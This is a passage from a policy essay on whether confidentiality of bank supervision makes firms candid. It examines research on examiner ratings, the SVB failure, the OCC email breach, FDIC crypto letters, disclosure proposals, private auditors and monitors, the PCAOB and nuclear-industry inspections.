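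None of these studies compares secrecy with publication, so banks might have shaded their estimates even more if supervisors had published them. The studies do show that secrecy is not enough to make banks candid when they have another financial reason to shade their answers. An honest estimate costs a bank capital whether or not anyone outside the agency sees it. The bank also still has some reason to worry about investors, because the private estimates are used to calculate a capital ratio that it publishes.

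Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly. Supervisors can compare banks' answers, as the researchers did, but a bank that expects the comparison may report what it thinks the other lenders will report. The comparison is also possible only because several banks hold the same loan, so it would not help with a problem at a single firm.

These estimates are also answers to a direct question, and answering direct questions truthfully is the least that candor requires. If some banks shade those answers, they are unlikely to volunteer everything they were not asked about.

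### What examiners learn by visiting

If banks tell examiners things they would never publish, examiners' ratings should contain information that public figures do not. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings of bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Their data cover 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023.

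The researchers first built a model to predict each rating from the company's previous rating, its financial reports and, if its shares were traded, market data. The model explains 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. They then measured how far examiners' ratings differed from the predictions. The average gap was 0.219 of a grade, about the same as if one rating in five were off by a single grade and the rest matched.

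The gap shrank when examiners had less access to private information or the public had more, as we would expect if the gap partly reflects such information.

| Circumstance | Change in the average gap, in grades | Share of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners work off site rather than at the company | −0.027 | 12% |
| Examiner's office is 50 miles or more away, rather than under 25 | −0.033 | 15% |
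| Investors trade the company's shares | −0.042 | About 20% |

The effect of working off site was concentrated among privately held companies, which outsiders know least about. Beyhaghi and colleagues also compared different examiners' ratings of the same company. Distance still mattered in that comparison, but the effect of working off site weakened, possibly because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations.

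These effects are modest. Examinations conducted at the company rather than from the examiners' own office have about three more surprising ratings per hundred. But the model may understate the value of private information, because one of its inputs is the previous rating, which is itself confidential and reflects what examiners learned last time. If a company admitted to weak controls in 2015 and nothing changed, its 2016 rating would look predictable.

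The gap between actual and predicted ratings also reflects factors other than information. Some examiners are consistently tougher than others. During the global financial crisis, ratings were on average 0.28 of a grade more lenient than the model predicted, which is hard to attribute to good news that banks shared in private.

The main difficulty in using this study to support the candor argument is that the Federal Reserve kept all these ratings secret, so the study has no public examinations to compare them with. Like Berger and Davies' 1998 study, it also cannot separate what managers volunteered from what examiners found themselves.

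In the study, a supervisor's rating one grade harsher than predicted led to a 5.9% fall in a company's assets and slower lending, a measure of what it risks from the supervisor alone.

### Hackers in the supervisor's email

In 2025 American banks learned that hackers had been reading the OCC's email. The breach lasted from May 2023 until February 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reported that the hackers got into more than 100 accounts and are thought to have accessed more than 150,000 messages. The OCC acknowledged that the messages included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

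That April, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically, Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, citing people familiar with the matter. Both banks declined to comment. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that Bank of America had also paused some electronic sharing. Some banks had learned from the press, rather than from the OCC, how serious the breach was.

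The OCC said that its examiners inside the banks still had the access they needed during the pause, and nothing in the reports suggests that the banks hid anything from them, so the pause was not a general refusal to talk. The banks also feared a different harm from ordinary publicity, since the OCC's files can include reports on weak points in a bank's computer systems, which a thief could use directly.

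Still, the episode is the closest banking parallel to the Danish release. The secrecy law had not changed, but the banks had learned that it did not keep their information safe, and within weeks at least two banks were sending less information. Citigroup carried on as before. It was already under an OCC enforcement order and, as Robertson and colleagues note, tighter oversight than its peers. It may have felt less able to annoy its supervisor, although one bank's choice is weak evidence.

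The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded in July 2026 with a joint *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*, which lets banks flag sensitive documents. Its examples include succession plans and the technical details of weak computer controls. Examiners can read flagged documents at the bank or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary, so that the agency stores less. They will tell banks about the option at the start of an examination.

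A week later, the American Bankers Association and other trade groups issued their own guide, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations release best practices for sharing sensitive data with regulators* (2026) reported. The guide contains some of the clearest evidence that banks withhold information. The version from SIFMA, a securities industry group, is *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), which draws on a survey of financial institutions and discussions with them. Some institutions give examiners only an oral briefing on especially sensitive strategic and financial material, or decline to provide certain files. Some also choose not to share information about their security.

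The guide does not cover how many institutions do this or how examiners reacted. Its publishers want regulators to collect less, so they had a reason to present withholding as normal practice. But they had no obvious reason to invent it, since withholding does not flatter their members. The material in question, such as merger plans and the results of attacks on a bank's own systems, is also what a bank would want to keep from a leaky agency. That fits the idea that banks share less when they doubt that a supervisor can keep a secret, and fits less well with the assumption that a confidentiality law is enough to reassure them.

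Oral briefings put the supervisor at a disadvantage even when they are truthful. An examiner with only notes of a conversation cannot check the wording later or show a colleague the document that would contradict it. SIFMA recommends letting examiners view much of the other material, including banks' AI models and the records of their testing, on systems that the bank controls and that can record what examiners view.

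The trade groups and the agencies still disagree about the most sensitive security material. The trade groups think that penetration test results and detailed network diagrams "should not be shared externally" at all. The agencies insist on seeing them, and examiners who decide after an on-site review that they need the information for their records can obtain it with their superiors' approval.

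## What does supervisory secrecy cost?

When a supervisor keeps information about a bank confidential, outsiders also find it hard to judge the supervisor. Files the Federal Reserve released in 2023 show that examiners saw trouble at Silicon Valley Bank and acted too slowly. Letters the FDIC released in 2025 show that it held banks back from cryptocurrency without having to explain itself in public.

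### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

Examiners saw part of the danger early. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) quotes their concern in March 2019 that the bank depended on investment firms that move large sums at irregular intervals. They issued a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) because management had not formally addressed this risk. They still gave the bank the best possible liquidity score, a 1, and did not lower it until August 2022.

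In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about liquidity, two of them "matters requiring immediate attention", the urgent kind of MRA. They also proposed lower ratings that autumn. Officials delayed the decision for six months to gather more evidence, partly because a different team had rated the bank satisfactory in May. Staff later told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The bank's overall rating fell from 2 to 3 in August 2022, five months after interest rates began to rise.

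That November, examiners told SVB that its model of interest-rate risk was unreliable and gave a false sense of safety. They scheduled a full review of the risk for May 2023.

On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2 billion in capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10. According to the Federal Reserve (2023), the bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, triple the average for its peers. Supervisors had planned since August 2022 to make its directors sign an agreement to fix the underlying problems, but it was still a draft when the bank closed.

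More candor from SVB would probably not have saved it. Its managers did not understand some of the risks, so they could not have disclosed them, and the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had already flagged the bond losses in June 2022. Candor is useful only if supervisors act on what they hear, and officials took about nine months to lower a rating that examiners already thought was too high.

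### What depositors and investors could not see

SVB's public financial reports showed its bond losses, but its ratings and the 31 findings were secret, as was a restriction on acquisitions that the Federal Reserve had imposed in September 2022. When the company asked investors for $2 billion, it was not allowed to tell them about the ratings, the findings or the restriction.

Secrecy also affected who sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. SVB's chief executive was a director, and senior officials considered removing him once they were discussing a downgrade of SVB. The Federal Reserve OIG found that they kept him because his removal might have revealed confidential supervisory information and signaled SVB's decline to the market.

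It is less clear that publishing SVB's ratings would have prevented its failure. Mehran and Spatt, who want supervisors to publish ratings, concede on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that full disclosure would most likely not have helped, because the assessments themselves were so poor. Depositors would have seen a 1 for liquidity in early 2022 and, even on the day the bank failed, a 2, or satisfactory, for both liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

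The findings would have been more useful than the ratings, but a reader would have had to pick out the important ones. Of the 31 findings, six concerned liquidity, one concerned interest-rate risk, and nearly half concerned computer systems, data and vendors.

Defenders of supervision can reply that SVB was unusual. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of American bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. It found that ratings strongly predicted failure within a year, and that sudden withdrawals very rarely came before a closure. More than 80% of failed banks had been under a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of surviving banks.

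They also tested whether stricter supervision makes a difference. Some banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who tend to be tougher, so which kind a bank had when the 2008 financial crisis began was largely chance. Banks with the stricter examiners recognized more losses and paid out less in dividends. Those that failed closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less. But banks with stricter examiners also lent less, which is harmful in a crisis.

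This is good evidence that bank supervision often works, but weaker evidence for secrecy. Correia and colleagues had no open system to compare with the secret one, and most of the failing banks were under orders that were public. Two of the three economists work at Federal Reserve Banks. Researchers without access to the ratings cannot repeat the study, so the public largely has to trust the best defense of the supervisors without independent checks.

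Defenders also argue that publishing bad news about a bank like SVB would only have started the run sooner. Mehran and Spatt say this fear is probably a myth. They point to a 2024 leak showing that 11 of 22 large banks were rated mediocre for operational risk and governance, and to a 2023 leak about regional banks. Neither leak caused a run. Their earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, cites Deutsche Bank, whose shares fell only 3% in July 2014 when the press reported American regulators' criticisms.

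These cases leave the question mostly open. Depositors have little reason to leave a large bank that has weak controls but is otherwise healthy, whereas SVB's deposits were mostly uninsured and its bonds were worth far less than it had paid for them. The timing of a warning would also have mattered. A warning in late 2021, before interest rates rose, could have led SVB to sell bonds without large losses, but one at the end of 2022 might only have made the run happen sooner.

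### The letters that told banks to pause

In March 2022 the FDIC began sending letters asking banks to pause crypto-asset activities. Grewal (2025), testifying to Congress for the crypto exchange Coinbase, cites letters dated as early as March 11. Four weeks after that date, the agency published a notice on how banks should inform it of their crypto activities. A bank that read only the notice would not have known that the FDIC was already asking other banks to pause.

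Coinbase had a research firm, History Associates, request the letters under the Freedom of Information Act. The firm then sued the FDIC, which by Coinbase's account had responded with broad denials and excessive redactions. The agency eventually released 25 letters it had sent to 24 institutions, with names removed. In February 2025 it released another 175 documents, shortly before a court deadline.

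Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman, said the documents showed that banks' requests had met resistance almost every time. Some banks got repeated demands for more information, some waited months for an answer, and others were told to pause or not to expand. He said the vast majority of banks "simply stopped trying."

One of the redacted letters published by the FDIC (2025), dated October 21, 2022, opens by describing a video meeting in May 2021 at which the bank's president and other managers told FDIC staff about a newly announced partnership. The managers had been open with the agency, and it was still writing to them about the partnership 17 months later. Banks that hear of such cases have a reason to say less about their next idea, even if the supervisor keeps what they say confidential.

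The FDIC had some good arguments for caution. Crypto firms were new and volatile customers, and the three main banking agencies publicly warned about the risks in January 2023. A bank may also want to keep its plans for a new product from competitors. Hill's summary is that of an opponent, since he had criticized the policy before he took charge.

None of this explains why the letters had to stay secret once the names were removed. They mainly recorded the regulator's demands, and a bank gives away little when the public reads them. Hill says the FDIC released more than the law required, which means its previous leaders could have released much of it earlier.

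### Whom does the secrecy protect?

In 1966 Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, complained that the banking agencies had long maintained "secret evidence, secret law, and secret policy". He thought this gave them far more unchecked discretion than they should have. Tahyar, who quotes him, argues that the problem has grown because examinations now cover much more than loans and cash. For example, regulators' guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies began as secret letters, which banks could not show to the clients whose loans were affected.

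In their article disputing the agencies' claim to own examination reports, Gannon and colleagues also argue that secrecy regularly protects supervisory staff rather than banks. Some critics think examiners are captured, meaning they have come to see things as the banks do, while others think examiners use their power to pursue political goals. Neither group can prove its case while the files stay closed, and the examiners cannot clear their names. Gannon and Tahyar are lawyers who advise banks and Steele is a former Treasury official, so their agreement carries more weight than another complaint from the industry.

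The files released so far give each side some support. Supervisors were slow to act against SVB, while the FDIC was quick to restrain banks that wanted to deal in crypto. But two unusual releases cannot show which fault is more common.

Inspectors general can read supervisors' secret files, so they can check an examiner's work without making a bank's words public. The FDIC's inspector general, for example, reported on the agency's crypto strategy in October 2023, more than a year before the letters came out. However, inspectors general choose most of their subjects, and a bank or journalist who disagrees with their conclusions cannot look at the evidence.

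Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, is more concerned with what secrecy keeps from everyone else. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, he argued in 2019 that customers do not hear about abusive practices that examiners find, and that investors buy bank shares without facts that other companies would have to disclose. Well-run banks also cannot use a good examination to win investors' trust. He does not estimate these losses, but Prescott's model offers a reason to accept some of them, because if well-rated banks advertised their ratings, investors could infer that the silent banks had worse ones.

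His complaint about history is harder to answer. While writing a book on the subject, Conti-Brown and his co-author found that agencies were withholding some records more than a century old and had deliberately destroyed others. Keeping a report from 1910 secret would not make anyone today speak more freely to an examiner. Without old records, the agencies also lose a way to learn which kinds of supervision worked.

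### Publishing the important findings

Several critics would release some examination material but keep most of it secret. In 2016 Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, suggested that large banks disclose significant findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls, but not their ratings. Managers would add their own explanations and plans, and the agency would check the text for accuracy, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC's Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info* (2016). Hoenig admitted that disclosure could destabilize banks already in difficulty, but he expected it to be the best cure for unanticipated crises.

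William Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposes disclosing some supervisory information after a delay of about six months. In Financial Advisor's *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), he says banks' urgent findings should be disclosed if they are costly to fix or affect a bank's profits or survival, as should agreements that restrict a bank's expansion. The delay would let managers fix simple problems and start on the harder ones. He thinks the SVB crisis might never have happened under such a rule.

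SVB's record makes it possible to check that claim against the calendar.

| What supervisors told SVB | When they told it | Public after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Two urgent findings on liquidity | November 2021 | May 2022 |
| Three urgent findings on its board, audit and risk management | May 2022 | November 2022 |
| Restriction on acquisitions | September 2022 | March 2023, the month it failed |
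| Unreliable model of interest-rate risk | November 2022 | May 2023, if at all, since the finding was not marked urgent |

Dudley's rule would have given investors one useful warning about ten months before SVB failed, early enough for them to press the bank to raise capital. The finding most directly related to the cause of the collapse would have reached them two months too late.

Both plans would make some banks less candid. Hoenig's plan implies that a bank would have to publish the finding at once. In the earlier arithmetic, such a bank would volunteer the problem only if examiners had at least a 50% chance of discovering it, compared with 17% under secrecy. Under Dudley's six-month delay, the threshold would be about 38% if fixing the problem in that time spared the bank half of the market's response. But a bank can rarely repair large loan losses in six months, so the delay would hardly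 help with those.

The damage would be smaller at the largest banks, where examiners work all year and have a better chance of finding problems themselves. Minor findings would also stay secret. The OCC and FDIC's new threshold for MRAs could make these easier to distinguish from serious findings, because it already ties most findings to material financial harm.

Dudley worries that supervisors would hesitate to issue a finding if immediate disclosure might set off withdrawals. Kleymenova and Tomy's study of enforcement orders is somewhat reassuring, since it found that regulators issued more orders, and sooner, once they had to publish them. But an order is more formal than a finding, and if findings had to be disclosed, examiners might give more of their warnings orally.

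Disclosing supervisory findings would let investors press managers to fix a problem and let anyone see how long a supervisor had let it continue. Dudley notes that 18 large banks had 221 findings outstanding in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, but outsiders could not tell which banks had them or how serious they were.

Hoenig's decision to leave out ratings looks sensible after SVB, whose ratings would have reassured the depositors who most needed a warning. But Mehran and Spatt argue that examiners delay downgrades because they fear being wrong or being challenged by the bank, and that publishing ratings would force them to justify the delay. If only findings are public, an examiner can describe a serious problem and still give a favorable rating without having to justify it.

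### Opening the files after a failure

A rule requiring release of supervisory files after a bank fails would put much less candor at risk. Release could no longer cause a run by then, and a bank that expects to survive has little reason to think about the rule. Its managers might worry more, since the files could help people who sue them, and they would worry most when the bank was close to failing.

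American law requires an inspector general to review any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, but lets the supervising agency decide whether to release the underlying documents. The Federal Reserve published about 25 documents on SVB seven weeks after the bank failed. It justified the decision in the *Preface* (2023) to its review by citing the "exceptional nature" of the events. Another agency, or the same one under different leaders, could decide otherwise.

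Releasing supervisory information lets outsiders challenge the agency's own account. The Federal Reserve's review partly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure on looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead blamed examiners for issuing findings that were not directed at the main financial risks and ratings that often bore no relation to those risks. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Bowman said that early results from a new review she had commissioned supported her call for different reporting practices among supervisors, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026).

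Disclosure under such a rule would come too late for a failed bank's customers, and it would give a lopsided picture, because the public would see supervision only where it had gone wrong. It would not show when a regulator had been too harsh with healthy banks. For example, the rule would not have disclosed the FDIC's pause letters unless the banks that received them had failed.

For those cases, Conti-Brown has a more suitable suggestion, which is to release everything after a fixed period. He compares this with the Federal Reserve's deliberations on interest rates, which become public after five years. He would prefer a wait of years but would accept decades. The OCC has proposed 25 years. A bank might still be cautious about admitting something that could lead to a lawsuit if the admission would become public in five years. That risk would be much smaller if agencies released only their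 own demands, with banks' names removed.

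## How does a private auditor's access under contract differ?

Banks also show their files to private outsiders. Financial auditors check a company's accounts, and other reviewers assess whatever a client asks them to, such as a bank's computer security or the safety of an AI developer's model. They see what their contracts allow, and their promises of secrecy are weaker than an examiner's because a court can override a contract.

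### A contract, clause by clause

Suppose the bank that hid a property developer's troubles by making new loans now hires consultants to review its lending on office buildings. The terms below are common in such contracts, though all are negotiable.

| Clause | What the consultants get | What an examiner has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Office-building loans only, unless the bank agrees to add more | All the bank's affairs |
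| Access | Listed files, and interviews that the bank arranges | Every record and employee, and the power to question people under oath |
| Non-disclosure | A promise to the bank to keep its information secret unless the law requires disclosure | Secrecy under statutes and regulations, which bind the bank too |
| Review before publication | The bank reads the draft, corrects errors and may have to approve any release | The bank can dispute the findings but cannot stop the report, which stays secret |
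| Redaction | The bank removes what it considers too sensitive | The bank can flag sensitive material, but the agency decides how to handle it |
| Return of data | The consultants return or destroy the bank's documents soon after finishing | The agency keeps its copies, sometimes for decades |
| Liability | A limit on what the consultants owe the bank if they make a mistake | No contract to sue over, and broad legal protection for supervisors' judgments |
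| Termination | Either side can leave after giving notice | The bank cannot dismiss its examiner |

The scope clause alone could keep the consultants from finding the problem. If the bank recorded the developer's new loans as general business credit, the consultants could read every office-building file without seeing those loans. An examiner who wondered where the developer's payments came from could ask for records of everything the bank had lent the developer. To see the same records, the consultants would have to ask the bank to widen the contract, and the bank could refuse.

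Some contracts call for candor. At the end of a financial audit, the company's managers sign a letter confirming that they have told the auditor about matters such as known fraud. SEC rules also forbid a public company's officers to mislead its auditor, including by leaving out facts without which their statements would be misleading.

A financial auditor has more leverage than a consultant when a client refuses access. The auditor can decline to give a clean opinion, which an American public company needs to satisfy the SEC's filing rules. A consultant hired by a bank can only note in its report that it did not see certain files. If the bank controls publication, perhaps nobody outside the bank will read that note.

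The clauses on redaction and return of data make it safer for the bank to open its files, since they leave less for a thief or a plaintiff to find later. They also make the consultants' work harder to check. A reader of the published report cannot tell whether the bank removed a customer's name or an embarrassing finding, and nobody can test the consultants' conclusions against copies they have destroyed.

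In 2006, American bank regulators warned banks against signing audit contracts that limit their auditors' liability, because such limits might make auditors less objective. The regulators themselves are hard to sue. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a shareholder who blamed a savings association's losses on negligent supervision by federal officials.

### What a plaintiff can get from the auditor

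A non-disclosure agreement binds only the people who sign it. If a plaintiff subpoenas the consultants' notes, the contract usually lets the consultants comply after warning the bank. The bank examination privilege does not protect the notes, because it covers regulators' opinions, not consultants'.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether auditors' papers should have their own protection. The IRS wanted papers in which Amerada Hess's auditor had estimated how much tax the oil company might owe if it lost disputes over its returns. An appeals court had shielded such papers, fearing that companies would otherwise be less open with their auditors.

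The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It described the auditor of a public company as a "public watchdog" with duties to investors and creditors. It reasoned that a company that held back information would risk losing its clean opinion, and that responsible managers would not take that risk to hide a doubtful tax position.

The Supreme Court rejected the candor argument for audits in *Arthur Young*. Eight years later, the appeals court in *In re Subpoena* accepted much the same argument for banks. Neither court had evidence of how companies behave. If the threat of a bad opinion is enough to make a company open with its auditor, an examiner's much greater powers ought to be enough to make a bank open with its examiner. The comparison is not exact, because *Arthur Young* concerned a government demand under a broad tax statute, but it casts some doubt on the view that supervision could not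 work without secrecy.

Section 1828(x) protects legal advice that a bank shows its supervisor, but it does not cover advice shown to a private auditor. Most courts hold that a client who shows such advice to an outside auditor gives up the attorney-client privilege. If the bank gave its auditor a memo about the chance of being sued over the developer's loans, the person suing might therefore be able to obtain it.

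The auditor has to judge whether the bank has set aside enough money for lawsuits, and that memo would help. Since the 1970s, American lawyers have followed a professional policy of telling auditors little about a client's chances in a lawsuit, largely to protect the privilege. Here the fear of exposure clearly does reduce what an outsider learns.

Papers that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit have more protection. The company generally loses that protection only by showing the papers to an opponent or to someone likely to pass them on to one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), an appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by sharing its analysis of a tax dispute with its auditor, which was not an opponent and had to keep clients' information confidential. Some trial courts have ruled the other way.

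Firms sometimes have a lawyer hire the reviewer, hoping this will protect the report from disclosure. Capital One tried this after a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. Its lawyers engaged the security company Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank, to investigate. In 2020 judges ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The ruling gives firms a reason to ask reviewers to report orally.

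### When an auditor must go to the authorities

A consultant normally owes its findings only to the client. The auditor of a public company has a further duty under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which sets out a series of steps for the auditor to follow.

An auditor that comes across signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts. It must inform management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. These duties apply even if the act is too small to affect the accounts.

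The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, if management and the board have not dealt with it properly, and if that failure would probably lead the auditor to resign or change its usual opinion. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

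Private plaintiffs cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that deliberately fails to send it.

Managers who admit a crime to their auditor can therefore keep it from reaching the SEC by this route if they deal with it promptly. That should make them more willing to talk than they would be under a rule requiring the auditor to report every illegal act at once. But the company's own managers and directors get the first chance to decide what to do, even when they broke the law themselves.

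Few cases reached the last step in the early years. By May 2003, more than seven years after Congress passed the law, the SEC had received only 29 reports, according to Congress's audit agency (GAO 2003). Eight led to enforcement actions against the companies, 10 were still under investigation, and the SEC had closed 11 without formal action. The SEC also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report. The total may be small because companies usually fixed problems once an auditor raised them, or because auditors avoided conclusions that would have forced them to report a client.

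### Britain's skilled persons

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, British regulators can send a private reviewer into a firm and require a report. The reviewer, called a "skilled person", is often an accounting, law or consulting firm.

When the reviewer has a contract with the firm, the regulator's rules set many of the terms. The contract must let the reviewer take concerns straight to the regulator and waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The Act also requires anyone who provides services to the firm to give the reviewer reasonable help, and a court can enforce that duty. The firm does not have to hand over legally privileged advice, which avoids the dispute that American banks have with their examiners.

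The firm and the regulator see the report, but the public usually does not. Section 348, the secrecy statute, binds skilled persons as well as regulators. An official of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in evidence to an American court that this duty enables firms to provide sensitive information (*Leopold v. DOJ*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

Parliament can get around that secrecy. The FCA commissioned a skilled-person report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. In 2017 it published only a summary, saying the law prevented it from releasing the rest without consent. The full report leaked, and a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018.

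A firm has little reason to be franker with a skilled person than with the regulator, since it knows the regulator will hear whatever it says. The skilled person mainly adds expertise and time. A skilled person who spends months in one part of a firm is more likely to find a problem without the firm's help, which gives the firm a reason to mention it first.

### The HSBC monitor

The dispute over HSBC's monitor is one of the few cases in which judges have closely examined the candor argument. In 2012, American prosecutors charged the bank over failures that let $881 million in drug money pass through its American subsidiary. They agreed to drop the charges after five years if HSBC improved its controls and accepted an independent monitor, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017).

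The monitor, Michael Cherkasky, had access under an agreement HSBC had signed, but the terms were close to an examiner's. HSBC had to give him all the information, records and employees he reasonably requested. If it deliberately gave false or incomplete information, prosecutors could revive the charges. His reports went to HSBC, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the FCA. They were to stay secret unless the law required their release or the Justice Department decided that releasing them would help it carry out its duties.

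In January 2015 Cherkasky delivered a report of more than 1,000 pages. Prosecutors summarized parts of it in a public letter to the court that April. They wrote that senior managers had pushed back against the bank's internal auditors, and that as a result one audit report was more favorable to the business than it should have been.

The trial judge, John Gleeson, ordered prosecutors to file the whole report with him. A member of the public with a complaint against HSBC then asked to see it. The government and the bank warned that publication would make employees less willing to talk to the monitor. Gleeson thought removing employees' identities would solve this, and in January 2016 he ordered the release of a redacted version.

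The appeals court reversed Gleeson in July 2017, and the report stayed sealed. The court held that he had no authority to supervise the agreement between HSBC and the prosecutors, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to see. It did not decide whether publication would harm candor.

The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, tried again to get the report under the Freedom of Information Act. After the appeals court in Washington sent their case back in 2024, Judge Rudolph Contreras read the redacted report himself. In January 2026 he let the Justice Department withhold all of it.

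The candor argument only partly persuaded Contreras. He doubted that the risk of partial release would make banks "far less" cooperative when they had promised to cooperate or face prosecution. Judge J. Skelly Wright had raised a similar doubt in an earlier case in 1978, noting that the Comptroller has plenty of ways to compel banks to cooperate. But Contreras accepted that employees would be more guarded, out of loyalty to the bank or fear for themselves, even if the report left out their names. This justified withholding findings based on what employees had said, but not the mundane passages about how the monitor worked.

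The need for foreign regulators' help was the deciding factor. Cherkasky had needed their permission to see client records abroad, and they had expected the whole report to stay secret. The FCA told the court that it might refuse to share information with American regulators if outsiders could obtain that information through the courts.

The ruling is weak evidence of how bankers behave. The sworn statements about candor came from the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, the FCA and HSBC's lawyer, who all wanted the report kept secret. The judge had to decide only whether their fears were logical and plausible. The plaintiffs appealed, and the case was still pending in late July. In *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce predict that if the plaintiffs win, banks and examiners will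 avoid difficult conversations and written records.

### Secret if fixed within a year

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms. Congress created it in 2002 as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's oversight. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits and the firm's quality control system.

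The PCAOB publishes the problems it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its criticisms of an audit firm's quality-control system stay secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On September 1, the board released withheld parts of two earlier reports because it was not satisfied with the fixes (PCAOB, 2026).

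The PCAOB staff discussion draft *Illustrative Example of Modernized Inspection Report* shows how this works with an invented firm. The firm had failed to properly supervise the center that designed its AI auditing tools, and some of the tools were badly designed as a result. The public would learn this only because the firm did not fix the problem in time.

The rule punishes a firm for leaving a problem unfixed rather than for admitting it. In the earlier arithmetic, a firm sure it could fix the problem within a year would face the 17% threshold for secrecy, and a firm that expected to fail would face the 50% threshold for publication. The rule should therefore encourage firms to admit problems that are easy to fix, but do less to encourage them to admit deep ones. Dudley's plan for banks would reward a quick repair less, because it would release urgent findings even if the bank had fixed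 them.

Congress also gave these inspections a kind of statutory protection that it has never given bank examinations. Under the U.S. Code, documents that the PCAOB prepares or receives for an inspection are privileged in every federal and state court, closed to discovery and exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The protection has no exception for good cause and applies whether a lawsuit rests on federal or state law. The PCAOB can share the documents with the SEC and certain other authorities without losing the protection.

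Here too, secrecy makes it hard to tell whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2024, but in only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the overall drop at 1 in 14,000.

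A firm can contest a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version, both in private. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but labels this speculation. Its evidence includes the dates of the four reports, which were up to nine weeks apart after being identical the year before. Readers never see the drafts, so they cannot check whether this happened.

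Unlike a bank, an audit firm may tell its clients about the secret part of its report, and the post urges clients' audit committees to ask about it. If many committees asked, that could cause the kind of unraveling that is prevented among banks by barring them from disclosure.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, interview workers and watch them operate it. INPO gives its findings and a rating to the utility's management and does not publish them. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read the evaluations.

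INPO also collects reports on mishaps so that plants can learn from one another. It gave copies to the NRC on the condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

Exemption 8 covers only financial institutions, so the dispute was about Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outsiders. Until then, courts had generally asked whether releasing the information would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position.

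In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington voted 7 to 4 to make it easier for the government to withhold information that people provide voluntarily. Under the new test, the government can withhold it if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. The majority reasoned that people who volunteer information can stop if the government publishes it. When the government can compel the information, it will still get information, though the quality may suffer. INPO's reports met the new test and stayed secret.

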